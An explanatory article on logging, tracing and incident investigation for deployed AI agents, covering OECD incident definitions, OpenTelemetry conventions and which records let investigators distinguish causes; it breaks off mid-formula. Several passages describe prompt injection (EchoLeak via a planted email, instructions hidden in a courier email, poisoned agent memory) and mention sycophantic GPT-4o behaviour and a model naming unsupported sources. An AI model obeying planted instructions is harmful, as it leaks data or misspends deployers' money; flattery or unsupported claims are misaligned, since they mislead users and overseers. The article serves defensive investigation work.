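# Logging and incident investigation for deployed AI systems

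## Why ordinary error logs miss AI failures

Logging means recording what software does while it runs, and incident investigation means finding out what happened and why after something goes wrong. Both are routine in computing but become harder when the software is an AI system, which can misinform a customer, pay out the wrong sum or delete the wrong file while every program involved reports success. Finding the cause then requires records that conventional logging does not usually include.

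### The parts of a deployed AI system

An AI system is a model together with the software, instructions, tools and data through which people use it. The model is a large trained network that takes in text and returns text. It usually runs on the servers of the company that developed it (the provider). The organisation that puts the system to use is the deployer. Many deployed systems are agents, which carry out a task over many steps by calling tools. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, distinguish the model from the system prompt, the scaffolding, the tools and the outside information that reaches an agent, and argue that a problem in any of these can contribute to harm.

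Suppose an online shop deploys an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a blender bought 45 days ago has stopped working and asks for a refund. The message goes first to the scaffold, the ordinary code around the model. The scaffold assembles the context, which is everything the model reads before it produces an output. The context starts with the system prompt, which contains the shop's standing instructions, such as to stay polite and to refund no more than £100 without approval. It also includes the conversation so far, any notes the system has kept from earlier conversations with this customer (its memory), documents found by searching the shop's files (here, a page of refund policy), and descriptions of the available tools.

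The scaffold sends all this to the model. The model returns a tool call, which is a text request for other software to look up the order. The scaffold runs the look-up, adds the result to the context and sends the full context to the model again. The model returns a second tool call, for a £60 refund, which the payment service carries out and confirms. On the third call, the model produces a friendly message to the customer. This single run includes three model calls, two tool calls and a document search.

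Suppose the search found last year's policy, which allowed refunds for 60 days, but the current limit is 30. The shop has paid money it did not owe, even though nothing crashed and the reply reads well.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Whether the mistaken refund counts as an AI incident depends on harm. The most widely borrowed definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which developing or using one or more AI systems, or a malfunction in one, leads directly or indirectly to harm of four kinds:

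- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Their companion term, AI hazard, covers events and circumstances in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction could plausibly lead to such an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps both definitions for the OECD's reporting scheme.

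The refund is an incident, though a very small one, because financial loss counts as harm to property. If a clerk had noticed the old policy and stopped the payment, the run would have been a near miss, which is an event that could have led to an incident but did not. The OECD counts near misses as hazards.

Other bodies define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, counts "near harm" events as incidents, while the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has actually happened. The paper also found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries track them routinely. The distinction matters a good deal to a regulator deciding what companies must report, but less to an investigator, because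 the payment and the clerk's lucky catch have the same cause and the same record would reveal it.

### Logs, metrics, traces and observability

Engineers have three established kinds of record for running software: logs, metrics and traces. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises such records, defines each in its *Observability primer*. A log is a timestamped message from a component. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the share of requests in the last hour that ended in an error. A trace records the path of a single request through all the software it touches. It consists of spans, each covering one timed operation. The refund run's trace would have one span for the whole request and, beneath it, a span for every model call, tool call and search.

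Of metrics, logs and traces, logs alone are the least useful for reconstructing a run, because a log line may not be tied to a particular request and usually lacks context. A shared identifier helps by linking related lines. *Agent System Operations* (2026), which compares monitoring tools for agents, gives a sample log line that begins with a time, a severity level (INFO), a component name (PlannerAgent) and a trace identifier for a refund, which lets an engineer gather every line about that refund. Most of the tools it compares use metrics, logs and traces and add functions for agents.

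These records are supposed to provide observability, the ability to answer new questions about a system from what it has already recorded. By OpenTelemetry's standard, an application is properly instrumented when developers can troubleshoot a problem without adding more instrumentation. This is demanding because it covers questions nobody thought of beforehand. For example, if the search span in the refund trace contains only a duration of 80 milliseconds and a count of one document, the shop can tell whether the search was slow but not which version of the policy the model read.

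### Where conventional logging falls short

Ordinary software can also appear healthy while producing wrong results. The OpenTelemetry guide gives the example of a shop whose website is always up but does not always put the black shoes in the basket when the customer clicks on them. AI systems make this kind of failure much more common, and some of the methods engineers used to trace it no longer work.

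Web services attach a status code to every reply. Code 200 means success, codes in the 400s and 500s mean errors, and monitoring tools count the errors. The code shows only whether the request was handled successfully, not whether the answer is true. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) separates loud failures, which set off ordinary alarms, from silent ones, which return code 200 and pass every standard health check. Pandey and Singh found a silent failure while stress-testing a gateway, software that relays an application's requests to several model providers. Two processes were serving the same conversation at once. Each read the conversation history, added a new turn, called the model and wrote the history back, and whichever finished second overwrote the other's addition. Turns were lost, and the model kept answering from the history that remained. Latency, error rate and server health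 all looked normal. Pandey and Singh noticed the fault only because the tests also scored how well the model kept to its assigned persona, and those scores fell under heavy load.

Pandey and Singh, who work at Metriqual, a company in this field, conclude that the most severe gateway failures are silent. Their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent, which is weak evidence for ranking failures by severity. However, they published code that reproduces the overwriting fault, so that fault is not in doubt.

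Newer monitoring products store prompts and responses alongside processor load and latency, but *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) points out that somebody must still read those logs one by one to notice that the answers have got worse. In practice, that person is often a user. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) documented 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent that he built and operates. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of them, while 4,286 automated tests kept passing through most of the failures. Wu included only failures that the automated checks had missed for a time, so the 70% figure does not apply to AI failures in general. Sidhu and colleagues cite a broader analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

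Engineers usually start debugging by repeating the input that caused the failure, but a language model may respond differently the second time. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, but deployers cannot always adjust it. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature and returns no token probabilities, so a deployer cannot record how close the model came to a different answer.

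Faults on the provider's side add to the variation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025. One was in a compiler, the program that translates the model's code for a particular chip. This bug could let a prompt work on one request and fail on the next, and its behaviour changed depending on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. Another bug sent some of one model's requests to servers with the wrong configuration, about 0.8% of them at first. At that rate, an engineer who sends fifty independent test requests has about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

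An investigator also needs the text the system read. In conventional software, the code largely determines what happens to a given input, and engineers can look up the archived code. An AI system's behaviour also depends on what was in its context, which may have come from a web page or an email that no longer exists. Ezell and colleagues cite a demonstration in which testers planted instructions in an email and used them to extract sensitive data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant.

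This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. In Wu's system, a nightly job looked for themes across about 290 notes. One malformed character in text from the web broke a request, which returned an error message. A logging function printed such messages to the same output stream that the next program read as data, so the cache filled with lines like "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" instead of extracts from the notes. From these lines the model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest, and no alarm went off. The cached text made it possible to trace the invented crisis to a fault in handling a single character.

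A deployed system can also change when the deployer's own code does not. OpenAI offers a model name, "chat-latest", that always points to a recent ChatGPT model, and its changelog lists three updates to it between June and October 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. Behavior can also change under a more specific model name. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images. It kept the same model names and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

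Providers differ in whether they change the model behind an existing ID. Anthropic states in its documentation that it does not update the weights (the numbers that training produced) or configuration behind an existing model ID, though the short aliases for some older models move to newer versions. A fixed ID helps investigators rule out a model update as the cause of a failure, but it would not have exposed the faults of 2025, which were in routing, server configuration and a compiler.

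An AI product can also get worse when the model itself has not changed. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that its answers had worsened. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning before an answer. A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for more than an hour. A new line in the system prompt, meant to shorten replies, had also made the code worse. Customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Because each change reached different users on a different schedule, together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. A log of only the model's name and its final answers would not have been enough to tell the three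 causes apart.

### When a failure is inspectable

In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. Ezell and colleagues treat each possible cause of an incident as a hypothesis and link it to the information that would test it. Their approach suggests a usable standard for sufficient evidence: a failure is inspectable if the record could show a proposed explanation to be false.

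In the refund case, one engineer suggests that the search returned an outdated policy, while another thinks the model had the current policy and misapplied it. If the shop saved the exact text of the context, they can read the policy page in it and rule out one explanation. With only status codes and the final message, they can't rule out either, and the shop may well settle on whichever is easier to fix. A record can meet the standard without fully explaining the cause. For example, it can rule out an outdated policy without showing why the model misapplied the current one.

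"Hallucination", the usual word for fluent but false output, describes an outcome without explaining its cause. It would fit Wu's invented crisis whether the model had read error messages or good notes. An investigator could use the record to test the explanation that the model received error messages in place of the notes, because the saved input would contain one or the other.

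## What a record must contain to tell causes apart

A deployer has to decide what to record before an incident happens, without knowing which explanation will later need testing. It helps to list the possible kinds of cause and the evidence that would count against each.

### Three groups of causes

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of incidents into three groups: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They adapted this list from the methods that accident investigators use to study human error.

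System factors are development and design choices that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the feedback people give during training, the learning method, the system prompt and the scaffold. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

Contextual factors are specific to a particular use: how the user worded the task, which tools were available and what information reached the agent. With the same model and instructions, a support agent might normally look up a customer's order history but give only generic advice when a limit on requests blocks the look-up.

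Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent carries out the task, and they can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or action. For example, a coding agent adding card payments to a website could make an error of each kind. It makes an observation error if it overlooks existing payment code, and an understanding error if it misses that subscriptions need recurring charges. Building its own form for card numbers when a safer ready-made one is available is a decision-making error, and leaving out error handling is an action error. These names describe visible faults in an agent's output and do not imply that a model has a human-like mind.

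One incident can have causes in all three groups. Suppose text on a web page leads an agent to send private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, the scaffold's failure to filter it is a system factor, and the model's treatment of the text as a command is a cognitive error. The division is useful because different people can act on each cause. Ezell and colleagues accept, however, that system and contextual factors are sometimes hard to tell apart.

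Even a developer with full access may be unable to isolate one cause. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause this.

### Matching evidence to causes

Ezell and colleagues divide the evidence into three classes. Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of every component, including the scaffold's filters and parsers as well as the model. System documentation and access covers design documents, change logs, settings and, where necessary, the system itself. Tool information describes what each tool is, what it can do and what state it was in. For each item, they mark which groups of causes it can help to identify:

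| Class of evidence | Items that bear on one group | Items that bear on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompts and scaffold logs (system factors); user prompts and outside information (contextual factors) | Reasoning traces; the model's responses and actions; metadata such as timestamps |
| System documentation and access | Documentation, change logs and artifacts such as scaffold code (system factors) | Settings such as version, temperature and random seed; access to the model and system |
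| Tool information | Identity and version, permitted actions, usage guides, access requirements, stored user data, state, errors (contextual factors) | None |

The settings and the access are mainly for reconstructing an incident.

The table is a good guide to where to look, but not to telling causes apart. A reasoning trace is relevant to all three groups, but an investigator cannot tell from the trace alone which group the cause belongs to. The table lists user prompts only under contextual factors, but an investigator also needs the user's message to show that the model misread it. Separating two causes usually requires comparing two records.

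### Six explanations for one refund

Suppose a customer orders ten lamps at $48 each and one arrives broken. The customer writes to the shop's support agent and forwards an email from the courier. The agent looks up the order and refunds $480, although the shop owed only $48. The payment log has a single line, which gives the amount and the word "successful". At least six explanations fit that line:

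| Explanation | Record to check | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| The request was ambiguous: the customer did not say how many lamps broke | The customer's message, word for word | The message says that one lamp broke |
| A tool gave a wrong result: the order look-up returned $480 as the price of one lamp | The look-up's reply, exactly as returned | The reply gives $48 as the price of one lamp |
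| The model misread clear information and refunded the whole order | The model's tool call, before the scaffold processes it | The call asks for $48 |
| The scaffold made a parsing error: the model asked for 48.0 and the scaffold dropped the decimal point | The amount that the payment service received | The amount matches the model's call |
| Someone planted instructions in the courier's email | The email as the model received it, labelled with its source | The email contains no instructions to the agent |
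| The system prompt or model version had changed | Version identifiers for both, with the saved text of each prompt | Both match earlier runs that refunded single items correctly |

The investigator can start with the payment and work backwards. The payment service received a request for $480, and the model's call was also for $480, so the scaffold passed the amount on correctly. The look-up returned $48 per lamp. The customer wrote that one of the ten lamps was smashed, and the courier's email is an ordinary delivery note. The remaining possible causes are a misreading or a change of version.

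The model identifier is the same as last week's, but the system prompt is one day old. It adds one line to the previous prompt: "Refund damaged orders in full." The model may have followed that instruction. Engineers can test this by rerunning the saved context with the old prompt to see whether the refund drops to $48.

Misreading is the hardest of the six causes to establish. An investigator can refute it from the model's call, but can confirm it only by ruling out the other causes. Investigators therefore tend to blame the model when the record has gaps. If the shop had not saved its old prompts, misreading would have looked like the only remaining explanation.

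Diagnosing real failures also depends heavily on having the inputs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts mark the decisive step in each, the earliest point where failure became inevitable. They then had an AI agent search the traces for that step. It found 30% of the steps with the full trace but 19% when the traces lacked the inputs to each step. They also examined 184 failures in an older collection that kept only the agents' outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them. Even with the full trace, the AI agent missed 70% of the decisive steps, so a full record still leaves most of the work of diagnosis to be done.

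The records also need links between them. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents that made transfers in a simulated bank. Before each tool call, the agent cited the inputs it relied on by short labels such as "in-3". Two language models then tried to work out which saved records the agent had cited. In 28 cases, they could not know this without a table linking labels to records. When the table was missing, one of the two models, Anthropic's Sonnet, still named a source in 26 of the 28 cases. It was right in 22, but those answers were guesses that its evidence did not support. Both models gave more supported answers when they had the table.

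Yun and colleagues also treat the user's request as a separate record. If that request is missing, a document that quotes or impersonates the user cannot replace it. The lamp shop would therefore store the customer's message and the courier's email as separate, labelled items. If both were in one block of text, a sentence planted in the email could be mistaken for something the customer wrote.

### Extra records for an agent under attack

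If someone did plant instructions, the investigator also has to find out how they got in and what they could reach. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to list what a report on an attacked agent should contain. The list adds several items to those of Ezell and colleagues, and the lamp refund can illustrate each.

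The first addition is a log of everything the agent reads from and writes to its memory. The malicious email might have arrived a month before the refund and led the agent to save a note that this customer always gets full refunds. The context of the refund run would contain the note but not the email. Investigators could trace the note back to the attacker only if the log showed when the agent wrote it and what the agent had just read.

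The record must also cover delegation between agents. Suppose one agent sorts incoming messages and passes refund requests to another. An investigator needs the whole chain of who asked whom, back to the person or agent that started it. The investigator also needs the identity behind each tool call, because an agent that borrows a staff member's permissions can do different damage from one with its own account. The record should include the messages between the agents too. If the sorting agent shortened "one broken lamp" to "broken lamp order", the refund agent may have correctly handled the request it received, and the error occurred in the handover.

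Trust boundaries define whose instructions an agent may follow and which material it should treat only as information. They can determine whether an event was an attack on the agent. If the shop told its agent to obey emails from the warehouse manager, and the manager ordered the refund by email, the agent worked as designed.

Pustozerova and colleagues also ask for the agent's level of autonomy, both as designed and during the incident. The shop's rules may require a person to approve refunds above $100, but someone may have switched approval off during a busy week. For tools and groups of agents, they likewise ask for a record of both what was available and what the system used.

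These additions rest on expert judgement. Nobody has tested whether they would have identified the causes of past attacks, and the team calls its scheme preliminary. But the scheme addresses a known gap. Wang and colleagues found that logging methods for agents record inputs and outputs far more consistently than the permissions behind an action.

The wider principle is auditability, which means that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards. Under this principle, developers build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. They also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers adapt the logging to their own use and protect the logs. When agents from several organisations work together, whoever runs the coordinating software has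 to keep the separate records consistent.

Auditability also covers how retrieved information influenced a decision, which is harder to record. A log can show that the courier's email was in the context and that the model cited it, but as Yun and colleagues point out, a citation does not show that the source affected the model's choice.

### What to publish and what to keep for investigators

People outside the companies involved usually have much less to work with. Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, the vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let testers extract sensitive data by email. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could suggest a cause in each of their three groups but could not pin any of them down:

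- System factors: the scaffold neither caught the malicious input nor stopped confidential data from leaving, but its design is not public.
- Contextual factors: a malicious email was in an inbox that Copilot could read, but public sources say little about which emails would have worked.
- Cognitive errors: the model may have failed to distinguish the email's commands from the user's request, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway.

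The two possible cognitive errors call for different repairs. Clearer labels on outside text might help a model that cannot distinguish a command from a document, but would do little for a model that can and still follows the document's instructions. To determine which error occurred, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces. They would also need the change logs for Copilot's defences to judge whether Microsoft's fix removed the cause.

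Publishing all this would expose users' messages and companies' designs. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what belongs in an incident report from what companies should keep for investigators who ask. The report would give the exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and non-sensitive settings such as temperature. It would also describe each tool, including its version, the actions it allows and the data it collects about users. It would include activity logs only in redacted form, or as extracts that reveal nothing about users.

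Developers and deployers would keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps and anonymised identifiers for users and sessions, as well as change logs for each new version. For every interaction with a tool, they would record the calls the agent attempted, the replies, any errors, how the agent gained access, and the tool's state before and after. The activity log may not contain all of this. For example, a log of browser snapshots may not show that the user agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session. For severe incidents, investigators may also need the scaffold's code or direct access to the model.

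In the lamp case, the public report could name the model version and the payment tool and state that the agent refunded ten times the right amount. An investigator could use the retained records to choose between the six explanations, which readers could not do from the report alone.

Pustozerova and colleagues give a security reason for keeping the two separate. If a company must report incidents in detail, an attacker could cause an incident just to force confidential information into the report.

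### Which fields to keep first

A complete record of every run takes up storage and captures whatever customers type, along with any private files the agent opens. This is a serious objection, and Pustozerova and colleagues say that researchers have yet to examine the trade-off between evidence, cost and privacy in depth. A deployer that cannot keep everything can rank the fields by how many explanations each one tests. For the lamp refund, the order would be:

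1. The full context, with each part labelled by source. It tests four of the six explanations directly (an ambiguous request, a wrong tool result, planted instructions and a changed prompt), and nobody can establish a misreading without it.
2. The model's unprocessed output and the exact arguments each tool received. Together they separate a parsing error in the scaffold from everything that happened earlier.
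3. Identifiers for the versions of the model, system prompt and scaffold. These take up almost no space and show whether anything changed.
4. Memory writes, messages between agents, and the identity behind each action. They reveal where planted or garbled text came from, so they move up the list for any agent that has a memory or works with other agents.
5. Reasoning traces. They can suggest where a misreading began, if they are reliable.
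6. Durations, token counts and costs. They test none of the six.

The customer's words are the most useful field in the record and also the most intrusive. If the shop does not store them but keeps its system prompts, version identifiers, tool calls and the prices that the look-up returned, it can still test for a wrong tool result, a parsing error and a change of version, but it cannot distinguish between an ambiguous request, a planted instruction and a misreading, because all three depend on the missing text.

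Storage costs are easier to reduce. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest recording a version number for outside data that rarely changes, and keeping a full copy only if the data has no versions or the agent can alter it. The lamp shop would store its refund policy once, no matter how many runs used it. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an incident is more likely or would do more harm, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases.

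Another reason to put the context first is that it is easily lost. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) orders the evidence in an AI system by how quickly it disappears. The working memory of the chips that run the model goes first, followed by the context, which usually disappears when the request ends unless someone logs it. A model's weights last much longer, though a provider may replace the model in use without notice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want a verifiable, timestamped link between each behaviour and the exact model version, settings and retrieved data that produced it. Without that link, outside investigators usually cannot check that the model they are examining is the one that caused the harm.

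Experiments by Zhu and Pu (2026) in *TelemetrySuffBench* support prioritizing content over metadata. The researchers generated 216 faulty runs in which one step chose a valid reference to the wrong record and later steps acted on it without error. Given the full trace, five language models found the step where the fault began in 34% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Given little more than event types, statuses, tool calls and the links between steps, they detected nearly every failure but found its origin in at most 0.5% of cases. Almost all their answers pointed to the later step where the damage appeared.

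In further tests on 144 of these faults, Zhu and Pu removed one kind of content at a time. When they removed the choice itself, no model found the origin of any fault. When they removed the information linking references to records, accuracy fell from between 40% and 100% to between 9% and 66%.

The zero is partly due to the design. Zhu and Pu built the faults in pairs that look identical once the choice is hidden, so a model could at best guess between two origins. But on the real failures collected by Chen and colleagues, the models also found none of the decisive steps once Zhu and Pu had blanked out the content, compared with 10% to 24% when the content was included.

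Removing tool inputs and results, by contrast, did little harm in the synthetic runs, and four of the five models did as well or better without them. Every fault in those runs began with a wrong choice rather than a wrong reply from a tool. These results don't justify dropping the lamp shop's look-up results, because the shop has to test whether the look-up returned a wrong price.

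## How a trace is built and what it omits by default

Deployers usually use tracing to gather the fields they want from several programs, often running on several companies' machines. Tracing connects the steps of a run well, but most tracing software doesn't record the text the model read and wrote unless someone turns that on.

### How separate spans become one tree

In the blender refund, the scaffold, the order service and the payment service each write their own spans, and no single program records the whole run. Three identifiers make it possible to put the spans together afterwards. Every span has its own span identifier and a trace identifier shared by all spans in the run. Every span except the first, called the root, also has a parent identifier that points to the operation that started it.

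The process runs as follows:

1. When the customer's message arrives, the scaffold generates a random trace identifier and opens the root span.
2. For each operation inside the scaffold, the tracing library opens a new span, copies the trace identifier and stores the current span's identifier as the parent.
3. Before the scaffold calls the payment service, it attaches the trace identifier and its own span identifier to the request.
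4. The payment service reads them and opens a span with the same trace identifier and the scaffold's span as its parent.
5. Each program sends its finished spans to a central store, in whatever order they finish. The store groups them by trace identifier and places each one under its parent.

The identifiers usually travel in a request header called `traceparent`, whose format the World Wide Web Consortium standardised. OpenClaw's *Privacy and trace context*, part of the documentation for an open-source agent, gives this example:

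`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The four parts are the format version, a 32-character trace identifier, the 16-character identifier of the calling span, and a flag that shows whether the caller is keeping this trace.

A developer has to write the code for step 4. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support* shows how to do this for custom tools in the company's Copilot software. The tool extracts the `traceparent` value from the call and opens a child span under the caller's span. Without the extraction, the tool's span starts a separate trace.

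This procedure does not check that the tree is complete. The store can detect a missing parent because a child refers to it, but it has no way to detect a missing span at the end of a branch. If the payment service never sends its span, the tree looks the same as if the service had recorded nothing.

### The refund as a span tree

Here is the blender refund, with shortened identifiers and invented durations:

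```
SPAN                                ID   PARENT   SECONDS
invoke_agent refund-agent           a1   none     6.40
├─ retrieval refund-policies        b1   a1       0.08
├─ chat model-x                     c1   a1       1.90
├─ execute_tool look_up_order       d1   a1       0.21
│  └─ GET /orders                   e1   d1       0.17
├─ chat model-x                     c2   a1       1.60
├─ execute_tool issue_refund        d2   a1       0.74
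│  └─ POST /refunds                 e2   d2       0.69
└─ chat model-x                     c3   a1       1.80
```

The order service and the payment service wrote the two innermost spans, e1 and e2, and the scaffold wrote the rest.

The tree shows which operation started which, but it doesn't show how information passed between them. The second model call's input included the result of the order look-up, yet no branch connects that call to the look-up. The model's request for a refund and the tool call that carried it out are also on separate branches. A tool call identifier links the two, but the model's copy is inside its message, which default traces omit, so an investigator has to match the request to the call by time. Matching by time works here, but not if the model requests two refunds at once.

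### What the standard fields record

OpenTelemetry publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for span types and their fields, so that one company's software can read another's traces. The conventions for generative AI define the span names in the tree above. The main types in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover a model call, a document search, a tool call and an embeddings request (which turns text into numbers for searching). *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds types for creating and running an agent.

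Each field has a requirement level. Tracing software must fill in "required" fields, and "conditionally required" ones when the stated condition holds. It should normally fill in "recommended" fields. It records "opt-in" fields only when a user asks for them. The table lists the fields most useful in an investigation, as they stood in spring 2026:

| Field | Requirement level | What it helps to test |
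|---|---|---|
| Model requested | Conditionally required, if available | Whether the deployer changed models |
| Model that responded | Recommended | Whether a different model answered |
| Agent version (agent spans only) | Conditionally required, if available | Whether the deployer released a change |
| Seed | Conditionally required, if the request has one | Whether a rerun used the same starting point for random choices |
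| Temperature | Recommended | Whether a rerun used the same setting |
| Input and output token counts | Recommended | Whether the context was unusually short or long |
| Finish reason | Recommended | Whether the answer ended normally or hit a length limit |
| Conversation identifier | Conditionally required, if available | Whether earlier turns played a part |

A trace records the requested and responding models in separate fields because they can differ. A deployer that requests "chat-latest" sends the same name before and after every update, so the change could appear only in the responding model field, and only if the provider returns an exact name. The provider's name is required but less reliable. Many companies offer models through an interface that copies OpenAI's, and the tracing software may record "openai" for any of them. OpenTelemetry suggests checking the model names and the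 server address to identify the actual provider.

Tracing software fills in the conversation identifier only when the framework or provider manages the conversation history. A team that stores the history itself has to add the identifier, or nothing will show which runs belong to the same conversation.

Token counts are easy to misread because providers count cached tokens differently. These are tokens the provider has stored from an earlier request and can reuse at lower cost. The convention includes them in the input count, but Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, points out that OpenAI's own count includes them and Anthropic's does not. For a call with 10,000 input tokens, 9,000 of them cached, OpenAI's figure would be 10,000, while Anthropic's basic figure would be 1,000, with the rest in separate fields. Holloran is concerned that this makes cost calculations wrong,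 but an investigator could make a worse mistake and conclude that most of the context never reached the model.

A trace can also omit retries. Holloran notes that one span should cover a model call and any automatic retries. The span then accurately records how long the customer waited, but if the first attempt failed and the second succeeded, it shows only one slow success. To see the failed attempt, an engineer needs a separate span or log for each network request.

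### What the default leaves out

Recording anything the model reads or writes is opt-in, including input and output messages, system instructions, tool arguments and results, search queries and the list of retrieved documents. Tool definitions describe every tool the model could have called, and OpenTelemetry specifically recommends against recording them by default because they can be large. Each tool span can still include a description of the tool that ran. But if someone asks why an agent issued a refund, the default trace will not show whether it also had a tool for passing the case to a person.

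OpenTelemetry omits this material by default because it is sensitive and often large. Storing it may be subject to privacy rules, and an organisation may want different people to have access to operational data and to users' data, since an engineer investigating slow responses doesn't need to read customers' letters. Storage also costs money, and long messages can exceed the size limits of the systems that store traces.

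These are good reasons, but the default trace is a poor incident record. For the blender refund, it would show a successful call to `issue_refund` that took 0.74 seconds, but not that the call paid £60, that the customer bought the blender 45 days earlier, or what the policy page allowed. For the lamp refund, an investigator could use the same kind of trace to test only one of the six explanations, a change of version. Even then, it would show an edited system prompt only if the shop gave the agent a new version number for each edit. Zhu and Pu's models, given a similarly bare record, almost never identified where a fault began.

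Switching on the field for retrieved documents may not be enough, because the convention calls for at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document, but not its text. If the shop replaced last year's refund policy with this year's under the same identifier, the list of documents would look the same before and after. To tell them apart, the shop would need the input messages, which contain the page as the model read it, or a version number in the identifier.

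### Three ways to handle the text

OpenTelemetry describes three options for recording content. The default records none. The second puts the messages and instructions directly on the spans. OpenTelemetry considers this best when the volume is manageable and either privacy rules do not apply or the trace store complies with them, for example during testing before launch. The third keeps the content in a separate store and puts only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with high volumes or sensitive data, because the separate store can have its own access controls.

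For a deployer that expects to investigate incidents, the third option is the best. Engineers can use the span tree every day, and investigators can open the customer's message only when they need it. OpenTelemetry suggests building this option with a hook, a piece of the deployer's own code that the tracing software runs at each model call. The hook receives the instructions, inputs, outputs and span. It can upload the text, put a reference to it on the span, and remove or change anything before the text goes elsewhere. A deployer that uses the hook to strip out names should record that it did so, or an investigator may mistake the edited text for what the model received.

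The third option is also the least finished. The specification has only a "TODO" where it should explain how to record the references, so each deployer has to invent its own method, and another company's tool may not be able to follow the references.

Commercial products set their own defaults. Anthropic began a beta test of trace export from its Claude platform in October 2026, and the default setting is "Metadata only", according to Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026). Tracing in Claude Code is off until the user changes two settings, according to Anthropic's documentation. Cloudflare's gateway, by contrast, exports prompts and completions with its spans. Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry* lists them as `gen_ai.prompt_json` and `gen_ai.completion_json`. These names differ from those in the conventions, so a search for the standard fields would miss them.

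Documentation can leave a deployer unsure what a trace omits by default. Anthropic states that events exported from Cowork, its desktop agent, include only metadata by default, but Niemi reports in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* that Cowork includes full details automatically. The two accounts may describe different versions or set-ups. A deployer can settle the question by sending a test message that contains an unusual phrase and searching the trace store for that phrase.

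### An unfinished standard

The conventions are still changing. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved them out of its main collection into their own repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran reported that everything in it still had "Development" status, which means names can change.

The AI conventions have changed often. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. The spring 2026 text calls tokens written to a cache `cache_creation`, while Holloran's December article calls them `cache_write`. Older tracing software should keep using its old names until a user opts in to the new ones, so two services in the same run may record the same fact under different names.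 An investigator who searches a year of traces for one name may find that the records seem to begin on the day of an upgrade. Saving the version of the conventions with each trace would prevent this mistake.

Adopting the conventions also takes work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that each new framework requires finding places in the code to attach the tracing, mapping the framework's operations to the standard names, testing the result and maintaining it as the framework changes. The project is testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

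### How sampling loses the run that matters

Many deployers keep only a fraction of their traces to save money. Suppose a shop keeps a fraction *s*, chosen at random, and a fault affects *n* runs. Each affected run has a probability of 1 − *s* of being lost, so the probability of losing all of them is (1 − *s*)^*n*. The probability of keeping at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

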